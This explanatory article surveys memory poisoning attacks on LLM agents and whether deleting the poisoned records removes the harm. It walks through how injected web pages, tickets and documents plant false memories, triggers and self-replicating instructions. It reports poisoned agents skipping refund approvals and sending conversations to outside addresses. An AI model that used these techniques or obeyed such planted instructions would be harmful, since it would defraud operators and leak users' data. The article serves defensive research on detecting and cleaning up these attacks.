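# Persistence of poisoning attacks on LLM agents after the source records are removed

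## What agents store, what they learn from it, and what deletion removes

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work through a task step by step. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, which attackers can exploit. In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets false or harmful content into these notes, usually through a web page, e-mail or other document that the agent reads during ordinary work. The content then changes how the agent handles later tasks, often for people who have had no contact with the attacker. Whether deleting the bad entry stops the attack depends on what the agent made from that entry before it was deleted.

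### Why an agent needs memory outside its model

Most of what a language model can do comes from its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, observes that in deployed systems these weights typically stay fixed after training, which limits what the model can learn from new interactions. Any other information the model uses has to be in its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it for the current task. A larger context window (the most text the model can read at once) helps within a session, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) argues that it does not amount to a memory, because its contents don't carry over to the next session automatically.

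An agent without a store starts every task from the same point, which limits its work but makes its safety easier to reason about. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), such an agent behaves well if its current prompt is clean and it has authority for its current tool calls, regardless of what it read in earlier tasks. The paper contrasts this with agents that keep state, such as a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions and several operators. Something that agent read in March can shape, or even authorise, what it does in June.

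*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds sets of instructions that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory the higher-impact target for an attacker because it directly governs what the agent does.

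### How an agent writes, retrieves, summarises and extracts

The basic unit of storage is the record, an entry in the agent's memory or experience store that can be addressed and deleted individually. A record may be a single sentence or a trajectory, which is the log of one task, including the request, the agent's steps, the tool outputs and the outcome.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which content enters long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction in its input to remember something. Under the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the agent may also have to save whatever seems relevant, so the model judges each new piece of content against that policy. When the context window fills up or a session ends, the software may have the model compress the history and save the result, a step called compaction. Finally, the agent may turn a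 finished task into a reusable procedure. An outsider without direct access to the memory store can still exploit all four channels, because web pages, e-mails and tool outputs enter the same context as the user's words, and the model cannot reliably tell which text came from whom.

A store soon grows too large to read in full, so for each new task the software selects a few records, such as those closest in meaning to the request, and places them in the model's context. This step is called retrieval. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from, so a stranger's claim can later appear in the context as if it were part of the agent's existing knowledge.

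Summarising condenses many records into one shorter text, which the system stores separately. The summary loses some detail and may also lose the origin of each statement. Lin and colleagues add that when the system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the entry may rank higher in retrieval and appear more authoritative.

In skill extraction, a model reads trajectories or documents and writes a skill, which is a stored procedure in text or code for use on later tasks. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes one such system, in which a skill is a readable directory containing a main document of broadly applicable instructions, plus scripts, references and other files. The system collects trajectories, proposes changes from each one, and merges the changes into a single skill. The new skill is successful if the same model passes more unseen test tasks with it than with the old one. The model's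 weights never change, so all of the improvement is in the files.

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pipeline in four stages: load the experience, transform it into a skill, save the skill in a library, and select a stored skill for each new task, which is called routing. The router can pick a skill without anyone rereading the trajectory it came from, which is convenient for both the operator and an attacker.

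A self-evolving agent is one that improves after deployment by writing its own memories, rules or skills. One already available to the public is Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source framework that saves reusable procedures from experience as skills, loads them into future sessions and revises them during use.

### A false rule in a support ticket

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with a memory of this kind. The shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above 50 euros. An attacker files a ticket that falsely presents the end of this requirement as settled policy. The agent reads the ticket, writes the false rule to memory and grants the refund without approval. The task closes without an error, and the system logs it as a trajectory. That night a summariser condenses the week's memory entries, including the false rule, into a short digest of refund practice. A few days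 later, an extraction model processes the logged tasks and turns the refund, which went through quickly, into a refund-handling skill with no approval step. The missing step is the skill's only flaw, so it looks like an ordinary procedure to a reviewer.

When the shop discovers the fraud, it can remove the source document, the outside content through which the poison first reached the agent, which here is the ticket. Deleting the ticket from the helpdesk stops the agent from reading it again but doesn't change the agent's memory. Dash and colleagues contrast memory poisoning, which needs only one successful write, with ordinary prompt injection, in which hostile instructions must be in the context each time to have an effect.

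The shop can also delete the records that contain the false rule, in this case the memory entry and the trajectory. If it deletes only the memory entry, the next extraction run could produce the same skill from the trajectory. Once both are deleted, no later task can retrieve the false rule from them.

The digest and the skill remain. Both are derived items, which the agent made from a record and stored separately. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), a test of what agents can still reveal after a deletion, also defines a summary as a separate object from its source record. Deleting the record removes the addressed entry and its text but leaves any earlier summary unchanged. The same separation exists in consumer products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI tells users that a saved memory may remain after they delete the chat it came from, and lists the memory summary among the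 places they need to clear. To find every derived item, the shop needs provenance, a recorded link from each stored item to the records it came from. If the links are complete, the shop could attempt cascading deletion, which removes a record and everything linked to it. Otherwise, someone has to read the digest and the skill library and notice that a step is missing.

The last place an agent can store what it learns is the model's trained weights. Most self-evolving agents don't change the weights, and nothing in the example so far has changed them. But if the shop also fine-tunes its model (continues its training) on the logged tasks, the habit of skipping approval may end up in the weights. Deleting the trajectory afterwards does not change the weights, and they contain no separate entry for the habit that the shop could delete. The shop would have to go back to an earlier version of the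 model, retrain it on clean data, or try to edit the behaviour out.

Cleaning a poisoned agent does not recover money it has already paid out. Ding and colleagues treat payments, sent messages and deleted files as a separate class of consequences, which occur outside the agent and often cannot literally be undone. The deletion experiments concern cleaning the agent, not repairing this damage.

### Two families of attack

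In a retrieval-dependent attack, the poison works only while the record exists and the agent retrieves it. Dash and colleagues list what the attacker must bring about: a write to memory, control over the written content, and retrieval of that content in some future session. The last condition is out of the attacker's hands for much of the time. The chance of success on a given task is a product:

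$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Lin and colleagues report that an attack called InjecMEM, tested on one memory system, succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the poison. The rate for retrieval and success together was 35.6%. If both figures come from the same trials, the agent retrieved the poison a little under half the time. Competition from other records can make retrieval less frequent. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning through agent memory, attacks still worked but had weaker effects when the memory systems already held long, harmless conversation histories.

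Deleting the record sets the first factor to zero. If the record was the only carrier, the harm it caused ends there.

In the other family of attacks, the record has become a separately stored summary, skill, piece of code or set of weights. Deleting the record does not stop the harm, because the harm no longer depends on it. Ying and colleagues argue that this difference creates a new kind of risk. They describe earlier memory attacks as reaching the agent when it retrieves a poisoned record as context, whereas a skill made from that record is stored in its own library and can remain after the record is deleted.

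The contrast is easy to overstate, because a poisoned skill, like a poisoned record, must be selected before it can affect a task. The router selects skills, and under the threat model of Ying and colleagues the attacker cannot reliably control it. Weights are the exception, since the model uses them on every task, although what it learned from poisoned data may affect only some. Conversion also carries a risk for the attacker, because extraction compresses and rewrites the records and may drop the harmful step or make it conspicuous.

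An attack can also move from one family to another over time. On the first afternoon, the false refund rule is retrieval-dependent, and deleting the two records would remove it. Once the summariser and the extractor have run, deleting those records is no longer enough. To know which case applies, a defender has to check what the agent's software did between the write and the clean-up, since the wording of the ticket gives little indication of this.

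### Measuring what survives

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of test tasks on which the behaviour the attacker wanted occurs, by whatever criterion the study uses. The persistence rate compares that figure before and after a clean-up. Suppose the shop tests its poisoned agent on 100 refund requests that need approval, and the agent skips approval on 60. The shop deletes the records, repeats the test, and counts 45. Then

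$$\text{persistence rate} = \frac{\text{attack success rate after removal}}{\text{attack success rate before removal}} = \frac{45\%}{60\%} = 75\%.$$

The ratio compares only totals, so the 45 requests may not all be among the original 60. After the deletion, an agent may fail on some requests that it handled properly before.

There is a more serious difficulty. Agents make mistakes without any help from an attacker. The shop's agent might skip approval now and then because a customer is insistent, or because the written policy is ambiguous, and an automated judge might count a proper refund as an improper one. To find out how often, the shop needs a never-exposed control, an otherwise identical agent that never met the ticket. Suppose this agent skips approval on 15 of the 100 requests. Those 15 points were in both of the earlier figures and had nothing to do with the poison, so they should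 come off both:

$$\frac{45\% - 15\%}{60\% - 15\%} = \frac{30\%}{45\%} \approx 67\%.$$

The correction is modest here, but it can reverse the conclusion. If the count after deletion had been 15, the uncorrected rate would be 15/60, or 25%, and a reader would conclude that a quarter of the attack had survived. The corrected rate would be zero, because the agent would again be behaving like one that never saw the ticket. (All these counts are invented, and the correction is an illustration not taken from any of the studies.) The uncorrected ratio is too high whenever deletion reduces the attack at all and the baseline is above zero. The corrected rate means very little if the attack barely exceeded the baseline before deletion, because the denominator is then close to zero.

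The full calculation needs three agents: one that met the poison and kept it, one that met it and then had the record deleted, and one that never met it. The published designs tend to lack one of them. Saleh and colleagues compare an exposed-then-deleted agent with a never-exposed one, which saw a neutral message in place of the secret and otherwise went through the same steps. Their measure is the difference between the two recovery rates,

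$$\Delta\text{Rec} = \text{Rec}_{\text{forget}} - \text{Rec}_{\text{clean}},$$

where "forget" marks the agent that met the secret and "clean" the one that did not. This corresponds to the numerator of the corrected ratio. They say themselves that it does not estimate the fraction of information that survives deletion, since they have no agent that met the secret and kept it. Ying and colleagues have the opposite gap. Their persistence rate of 80% for extracted skills compares results before and after deletion, with no never-exposed agent to supply a baseline.

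A missing baseline matters more for some behaviours than for others. Saleh and colleagues used synthetic secret codes that an agent would not produce by luck, and in their main experiment the never-exposed agent recovered none of them in 200 attempts on either test set. For behaviours that an agent sometimes shows unprompted, such as issuing a refund without approval, researchers can't assume that the baseline rate is zero. Lin and colleagues also ask for a measurement before deletion, or a matched agent without deletion, to establish that the target was accessible. If the poison never affected the agent, a clean result after deletion doesn't show that the deletion worked.

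Evidence about removal is scarcer than evidence about attacks, and harder to produce. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieval, 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback, which means undoing what a bad record caused. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, while a claim of recovery has to cover the places where the influence could later become active again.

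To interpret a deletion experiment, a reader needs to know what the experimenters removed, what they left in place, and what they measured afterwards. An experimenter could delete the ticket and ask the shop's agent to state its refund policy, or delete both records and count unapproved refunds over the next hundred requests. An agent could pass the first test while the skill kept issuing refunds.

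## Poisoned memories that act only when retrieved

A retrieval-dependent attack succeeds only if the software selects the poisoned record and the model then acts on it. Attackers have worked mostly on getting records stored and selected, because agents tend to treat whatever their own memory returns as reliable.

### Three early attacks and the access they assume

*AgentPoison* (Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor attack in which poisoned records stay dormant until a request contains a particular trigger phrase. The attacker tunes the phrase so that any request containing it lands close to the poisoned records in the embedding space, the numerical representation that retrieval software uses to compare meanings. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack assumes the attacker can write directly to the memory database, which an outsider usually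 cannot do.

In MINJA, an attack by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who plants records through normal queries, using text that leads the agent step by step from a harmless question to a wrong answer. The attack can reach other users only if the agent shares its memory between them. The attacker also has to write a separate poisoned text for each question they want the agent to answer wrongly.

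The attack in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) requires neither database access nor a trigger phrase. The attacker supplies a document, such as a project's README file, to an agent that runs code it finds in documentation. The code builds a store of supposedly successful past tasks, some harmless and some containing an unsafe habit such as skipping tests. When a later task resembles one of these records, the agent retrieves the record as an example and imitates it. Srivastava and He describe the compromise as lasting until someone purges the memory. However, the agent they model also saves each new task that its software judges successful, so the purge would have to include any saved tasks that imitated the poisoned records.

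Wang and colleagues object that AgentPoison and MINJA both assume that memory stores text unchanged. Many current systems have a model extract and rewrite the important facts before storing them, which can drop the trigger, separate it from the harmful content or break up a chain of reasoning. They reran MINJA on agents for personal, medical and financial questions. With verbatim storage, it succeeded on 45%, 6% and 29% of test queries, respectively. On three systems that extract and rewrite, the rates ranged from 1% to 26%. Wang and colleagues designed a competing attack, so they had an incentive to make the older ones look weak, and MINJA did poorly on the medical agent even with verbatim storage. Still, it is plausible that extraction and rewriting can disrupt these attacks.

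### Measuring each step in current assistants

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of only one document, such as a web page, e-mail or code repository. When the user asks an assistant to process it, text inside the document leads the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to have exported files sent to a certain address. The attacker never sees the memory store and takes no part in the later conversation.

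To find text that works, one LLM proposed wordings and a second reviewed the failures, over many rounds. This produced a reusable template that fits many documents and false memories. The attacker can also reword the memory to make it more similar to the requests the user will probably make later.

The injection test used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The behaviour subset (500 pairs) concerned how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and the agent-action subset (200 pairs) concerned what it does with tools. Pulipaka and colleagues ran six models under two arrangements. Either the assistant writes its own memories through a tool, or a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to save.

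When the assistants wrote their own memories, five of the six stored between 88.6% and 99.8% of the false memories in the behaviour subset, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. The range was much wider on the agent-action subset, from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. The separate manager lowered the rate for every model, but most remained vulnerable. GPT-5.5, for example, still stored 75.0% on behaviour and 46.5% on agent action. The surrounding software also affects the rate, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it ran in a setup styled after Claude's or Gemini's.

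The later steps used 400 of the false memories. Each went into a store with harmless memories, and a new session began without the original document. Half of the later requests were on a topic related to the false memory. The behaviour tests were conversations of three to six turns, and the agent-action tests ran in a simulated environment. In the main results, an LLM selected which memories to load. Another LLM judged whether the assistant's conduct reflected the false memory. The ranges below cover the six models.

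| Step | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour: memory used, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent action: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent action: memory used, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Relevance affects both conditions. An unrelated request seldom brings the false memory into the context, and when it does, the model mostly ignores it. On a related request the memory looks like useful background, and the model can follow it while apparently doing what the user asked. (The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.)

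Pulipaka and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the steps to get end-to-end success rates. On related requests, these were 41.0–73.9% for behaviour and 3.0–66.0% for agent action. The 3.0% is almost certainly the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored the agent-action memories. On unrelated requests, end-to-end success never exceeded 5%.

The testers also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The attack can therefore work outside the laboratory, but these counts aren't success rates for deployed products, because the testers picked attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment. That selection explains how Claude could store 96% of the false memories here but 6.5% in the agent-action test. The manual tests checked only whether the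 assistant saved the memory, not whether it later acted on it.

A model that rarely stores false memories can still act on them when it retrieves them, so an operator can't count on it to disregard a false record already in the store. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the agent-action memories that it retrieved for related requests. Wang and colleagues found the same gap between storing and using false memories with Claude Opus 4.6. In Hermes Agent, where the model selects what to store, Opus stored their poison in 20% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12%. When a separate system wrote the memories and Opus only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

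### What dependence on retrieval implies for deletion

Pulipaka and colleagues deleted no records in their main experiments, so for their attack, the claim that deleting the only record carrying the poison ends the harm is an inference from how retrieval works. The same is true of the study by Wang and colleagues and of *MemoryDojo*, which both followed poisoned agents through many tasks without removing a record. The inference is strong because a model can't read text that the software no longer has. The operator may not know, however, whether they have found the right record or whether it is the only one.

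Given these retrieval figures, a clean-up could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an operator deletes the wrong record and then tests the assistant on 20 unrelated requests. At 3–8% retrieval, about one of those requests would retrieve the surviving poisoned record, and the model would probably ignore it. The assistant would seem clean, but a related request would still retrieve the record more than nine times in ten. To check the deletion, the operator therefore has to test requests close to the attacker's topic, which the operator may not know.

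Trigger phrases make poisoned memories even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues designed their attack so that requests without the trigger rarely retrieve the poisoned memories, and their poisoned agents answered ordinary questions about as accurately as clean ones. An operator who doesn't know the trigger could run hundreds of test requests and see nothing wrong.

Some assistants load every stored memory into the context instead of selecting among them. Pulipaka and colleagues included such a setting, modelled on ChatGPT. In these systems, the first condition holds on every task, and deletion is simpler to check because the operator can read the full list of memories the model will receive.

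### Whether ordinary upkeep removes the poison

Memory systems also merge related entries (consolidation), replace old information with new (updating) and drop entries that seem unimportant (forgetting). An operator might hope that, with enough ordinary use, these processes would remove a poisoned record.

Wang and colleagues tested this with their own attack, which they designed to survive extraction and rewriting. The trigger resembles a name, because models that rewrite text tend to leave names unchanged, and a linking sentence ties it to the harmful content so that the extractor keeps both in one entry. One poisoned record among 2,000 harmless ones was enough for success rates of 77–95% across three memory systems and three kinds of agent. Without the linking sentence, the memory system still stored the material in about half of the attempts, but the attack never succeeded.

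After planting the record, they ran 10, 20, 30 or 40 rounds of harmless dialogue under each type of upkeep, then sent requests containing the trigger. The attack succeeded 95–96% of the time after 10 rounds. After 40, it still succeeded 92% of the time under consolidation, 95% under updating and 90% under forgetting. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell more over the same period, from 93% to 81% under consolidation and from 94% to 86% under forgetting.

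Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons why their poisoned entries survive memory upkeep. Consolidation keeps coherent statements, updating overwrites entries that resemble the new information (and theirs resemble little else in the store), and forgetting spares entries that look important. They didn't test these explanations separately, but all three fit the purpose of upkeep, which is to remove redundant or stale entries, since a false entry may be neither.

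This differs from deliberate deletion, where someone has identified a record as bad and removes it by name. The 90–95% after 40 rounds shows that waiting is a poor way to clean up after this attack, but not that the poison would survive a deletion. The consolidation result is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues don't report which entry carried the attack at the end. Deleting the original record might have been enough if it was still there, but if consolidation had rewritten it into a new entry, the operator would have had to find that one.

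### Later tasks can write new copies

*MemoryDojo* tracks which entries carry the poison. Its experiments place one malicious instruction in a tool result during the first task of a sequence. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, retrieving memories before each one and writing new memories after it. The benchmark covers five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes and may revise old ones when new material arrives. Graphiti turns each session into facts about entities and their relations, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the original episodes. Letta has several tiers, including a core block that is always in the model's context.

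The analysis classifies each later task in which the agent retrieved poison by whether the poison came from the original entries (those that the first task wrote or changed), from entries that later tasks wrote or changed, or from both. The table covers 93 task sequences, each within one domain such as banking or travel. All of them used GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and a malicious instruction that the experimenters had tuned to each memory system. The last column is the total for retrievals that involved later entries, with or without an original.

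| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals after which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 52.3% |

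When the agent retrieves the instruction and obeys it, the task log records what it did, and the memory system may save that record as a new memory. In three of the five systems, more than half of the retrievals included a copy saved this way (last column). With an untuned instruction, the share was lower, from 18% to 40%. An operator who removed only the entries from the first task would have left these copies in place.

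The shares don't show exactly how much of the attack would survive after the originals were deleted, because the originals were present throughout. Deleting them early would prevent some of the copying, while deleting them late could let copies that had ranked too low to be loaded take their place. The classification also counts fragments that keep only part of the instruction's meaning and may do less harm than the original. However, the experimenters left retrieved memories out of the logs they passed to the memory systems, to stop old entries from being copied automatically. A product that logs the whole context would probably make more copies.

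Extraction helps somewhat. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the poison, keeping it in 60.8% of runs with the untuned instruction. But extraction and linking can also make the poison harder to find. In one Graphiti run, the stored episode contained the instruction word for word, but the facts returned by a search didn't mention it. An operator who checked only the search results would have concluded that the store was clean. In a Memora run, the search results looked harmless, but the software also loaded the poisoned episode because one of the retrieved facts was linked to it.

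In longer sequences that mixed domains, the attack became less frequent as tasks accumulated in four of the five systems, but it did not stop. The exception was Letta, whose agents still did what the attacker wanted on about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later, probably because the instruction had reached the core block. When each system started with about 50 sessions of earlier conversation in memory, Letta's rate fell to zero. In that setting, Memora's agents carried out the attack on only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of runs included at least one such task, so a low rate per task can still mean some harm in nearly half of deployments.

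### Suppressing suspect records instead of deleting them

The nearest thing to a removal experiment for this family is a repair method called DREAM, which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*. It deletes nothing. Each record $m_i$ receives a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the record's similarity to a query $q$ by this weight before it ranks the records:

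$$\text{score}(q, m_i) = w_i \cdot \cos(v_q, v_i),$$

where $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the query and the record. A record with a weight near zero almost never makes it into the context.

The method chooses which records to suppress by adding a little random noise to every embedding and scoring how stable each one is. The score combines three terms: the similarity between the noisy and original versions, the record's advantage over the average of the whole store, and another function of that same similarity. None of these terms requires reading the record's text. A record counts as suspicious if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, this would flag about a fifth of all records on each pass, which is a good reason to lower their weight reversibly rather than delete them.

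Suspicious records then lose weight at each step:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s_i)(1 - c_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the suspicion a record has accumulated and $c_i$ is how useful it has been in earlier tasks, both between 0 and 1. For the medical agent, Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$. A fully suspect record with no history of usefulness therefore has $\lambda_i = 4.4$, and a single step cuts its weight to about 1.2% of its previous value.

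With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, the defense cut AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate from 100% to 2.1% on questions about one set of hospital records (eICU), from 100% to zero on another (MIMIC-III), and from 60% to zero on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge reasoning questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut AgentPoison's success rates from 37.5–80% to 0–3.7%. MINJA's success rate with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 90.7% to 1.6% on eICU and from 90.8% to 12.0% on StrategyQA. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose in all these comparisons, for example from 70.8% to 85.0% on eICU under AgentPoison. The undefended MINJA rates are far above those Wang and colleagues measured, so results for that attack evidently depend heavily on the agent and the test.

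These results measure behaviour after an intervention on the records, which the attack studies did not do. They support the basic claim about this family, because most of the harm stopped once the poisoned records no longer reached the context. The result on StrategyQA with a different retriever was less clear. For GPT-5.4-mini, retrieval of the poison fell from 78.3% to 0.5% and end-to-end attack success from 88.8% to 2.0%, but Liu and colleagues still recorded 34% success at the reasoning stage. That rate appears to cover only the few cases in which a poisoned record was still retrieved. If so, it reflects the model's trust in its memory more than the effectiveness of the repair.

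The comparison also lacks a control agent that was never exposed to the poison. In the undefended StrategyQA run with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first retriever, the agent retrieved poison for 47.1% of questions, but the attack counted as successful on 80%. If both figures cover the same questions, the attack counted as successful on about a third of the questions with no poison in the context. Some of the successes that the method appears to prevent may therefore have been ordinary mistakes.

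Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the noise test could try to write records that stay stable under it. The usefulness term may also be a weakness. In the refund example, the false rule led to a task that closed quickly and without an error. If the system counted that as a success, $c_i$ would rise and the rule would lose weight more slowly, even if its embedding looked suspicious. The formula also works only where the software ranks records. If an assistant loads every memory into the context, lowering a record's weight has no effect, so the operator would still have to delete the record.

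## Summaries, copies and settings that remain after a memory is deleted

Suppressing or deleting a poisoned record does not remove other copies of its content. These may be in a summary, a second entry or, for agents that run on the user's own computer, a configuration file. The most carefully controlled test of what remains comes from privacy research, where the item to delete is a secret rather than an attack.

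### Recovering a deleted secret from a summary

Saleh and colleagues wrote 400 synthetic profiles for AfterDeleteBench, divided equally between two test sets. Each profile has background facts and a secret code. The software stores the code in a record, builds a summary by joining the text of all the records end to end, and then deletes the record that contained the code. The model then receives everything left in memory, so the test doesn't depend on retrieval finding the code.

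An auditor program then prompts the model for the code. An answer counts as a recovery only if it matches the code character for character. The result, $\Delta\text{Rec}$, is the recovery rate of the agent exposed to the code minus that of the never-exposed control.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, one direct question recovered 68% of the codes on the test set that resembled the development data and 64% on the set with unfamiliar templates and vocabulary. The controls recovered none, so these figures are also the values of $\Delta\text{Rec}$. When the memory held separate records but no summary, recovery after deletion was zero, so the leak came from the summary.

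The two-thirds average combines very different results for different types of profile. In three of the four types, at least one record had contained the whole code, and the model recovered it in 91% of cases on one test set and 85% on the other. In the fourth type, each record had contained only part of the code. The model recovered none of these codes, even when Saleh and colleagues tried seven other ways of questioning it.

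A second experiment, however, suggests that splitting information into pieces does not make it safe. Each code consisted of a region, a memorable word and a number, and the model knew the rule for combining them. After the deletion, the memory still contained the complete code in one condition and only the three labelled parts, stored separately, in another. Saleh and colleagues checked all 1,248 rearranged memories and found no complete code in any of them. The table gives the share of codes that each model reconstructed exactly, from 104 profiles per row. The controls again recovered none.

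| Model | Test set | Complete code remained | Only the parts remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similar to development data | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unfamiliar | 58.7% | 61.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Similar to development data | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Unfamiliar | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | Similar to development data | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Phi-3-medium | Unfamiliar | 97.1% | 92.3% |

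In half of the rows, the models did better with the parts than with the complete code, so the layout of the memory seems to matter at least as much as whether it contains the whole string. An operator who searched for the deleted code would have found nothing in the memories that held only its parts, and might have declared them clean.

When the memory lacked the number, no model reconstructed a complete code, but the models still gave the region and the word in 69 to 104 of the 104 cases, depending on the model and test set. Part of a poisoned rule could still do harm, even though two-thirds of a code may be useless to a thief. For example, if the shop's digest lost the statement that the approval requirement had ended but kept a remark that large refunds now close on the same day, the agent might still infer that it should not wait for a manager.

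### What removing the linked summaries achieved

Saleh and colleagues also tested a more thorough deletion. Their software tracks which records went into each summary. When someone deletes a record, the software removes every summary that drew on it and rebuilds those summaries from the remaining records. Recovery fell to zero in every setting where ordinary deletion had left something to recover, including the experiment with separate parts.

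Saleh and colleagues call their procedure an idealised upper bound on what provenance could achieve. The benchmark's own software made the summaries and recorded every source, so no link was missing or wrong. Each summary was a plain copy of its sources, so rebuilding it without the deleted record was certain to leave the code out. In a working agent, a model might merge a poisoned statement with several harmless ones and save the result without recording its sources, so the software would have no link to follow.

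It is also unclear how much such a deletion harms ordinary memory use. The agents passed all 100 checks of ordinary memory use both with and without the rebuild, but every fact in those checks also had support in records that the deletion did not touch. The checks could therefore reveal gross damage, but not the loss of useful information that existed only in a deleted summary.

Blocking new copies of a deleted memory does not remove the copies that already exist. Saleh and colleagues tried a filter that keeps a protected fingerprint of the deleted code and rejects any new memory with the same text. It stopped every attempt to write the code back, but the auditor still recovered 73.5% of the codes on the first test set, exactly as many as without the filter, because the summary was still there. In a fresh session, without the earlier questioning in the context, the model still gave the code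 for 68% of the profiles.

Without such a filter, checking whether a deletion worked can make the deleted information more likely to reappear. In one experiment, the software saved each recovered code as a new memory, as an agent might do with an answer it had just given. Qwen had already revealed 76 codes. In a fresh session, it repeated 64 of them when nothing had been saved and all 76 when the codes had been saved. The second test set showed a similar rise, from 58 to 69 out of 75, but the other two models showed no consistent effect. A shop that asks its agent to state the refund policy after a clean-up should therefore turn off memory writing first or ask a copy of the agent.

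The scoring can also be wrong. In one run, Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero because the scoring program did not look for the answer where the instructions had specified. The raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. After Saleh and colleagues matched the instructions to the scoring program, the official recovery rates rose to 72% and 75%. Operators who rely on automatic checks after a deletion should keep the raw replies and read some of them.

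The study's main limitation for the question of poisoning is that it measures recall, so the model only has to repeat or assemble text in its prompt. A surviving attack has to change what the agent does, and a model may read a false rule and ignore it. The earlier experiments on false memories suggest that models often don't ignore such a rule when the request is on a related topic. A digest with the same text would probably have a similar effect, but AfterDeleteBench did not measure this.

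The memories were also simpler than those of most real agents. The models did not choose what to store or when to summarise, and the summaries lost nothing. Recovery remained above 50% both when Saleh and colleagues stored the facts in a structured list and when the software retrieved only half of the entries. Neither change tests summaries that a model writes in its own words.

### Injected text that the agent writes again

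*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack study, provides some evidence on rewritten memories. The attacker has no access to the agent's memory or model, but places hostile instructions on a web page that the agent visits during an ordinary task. The attacker wants the agent to store these instructions and follow them in later, unrelated tasks, for example by sending the conversation to an outside address.

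Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of memory. A sliding window keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest as new text arrives, so an injected instruction should disappear after enough tasks. To prevent this, the injected text includes an instruction to keep returning to the attacker's page, and each visit adds a fresh copy to the window before the old one drops out. The other kind is a database that retrieves records by meaning, so an instruction stored during a shopping task might not be retrieved when the user books a flight. The researchers therefore surrounded the instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that some copy would be close in meaning to almost any request.

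The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the sliding-window test, the agent did three tasks that led it to the hostile page and then 20 unrelated tasks. The injected text was in the window in every round. Ordinary prompt injections, which lack the instruction to return, dropped out of the window once it had filled.

In the database test, the agent did 300 tasks that led it to the page, then the 20 unrelated ones. By the end, the database held about 240 copies of the instruction among its roughly 3,000 entries, compared with about 100 copies for ordinary injections. When the software retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were copies. Deleting a single record would have had almost no effect, because the next-ranked copy would have replaced it.

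Three hundred exposures is a lot, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that a single visit can have a lasting effect. The paper illustrates a single visit with medical and shopping scenarios, but these are case studies without success rates. An agent that visited the page once would presumably have far fewer copies to clean up.

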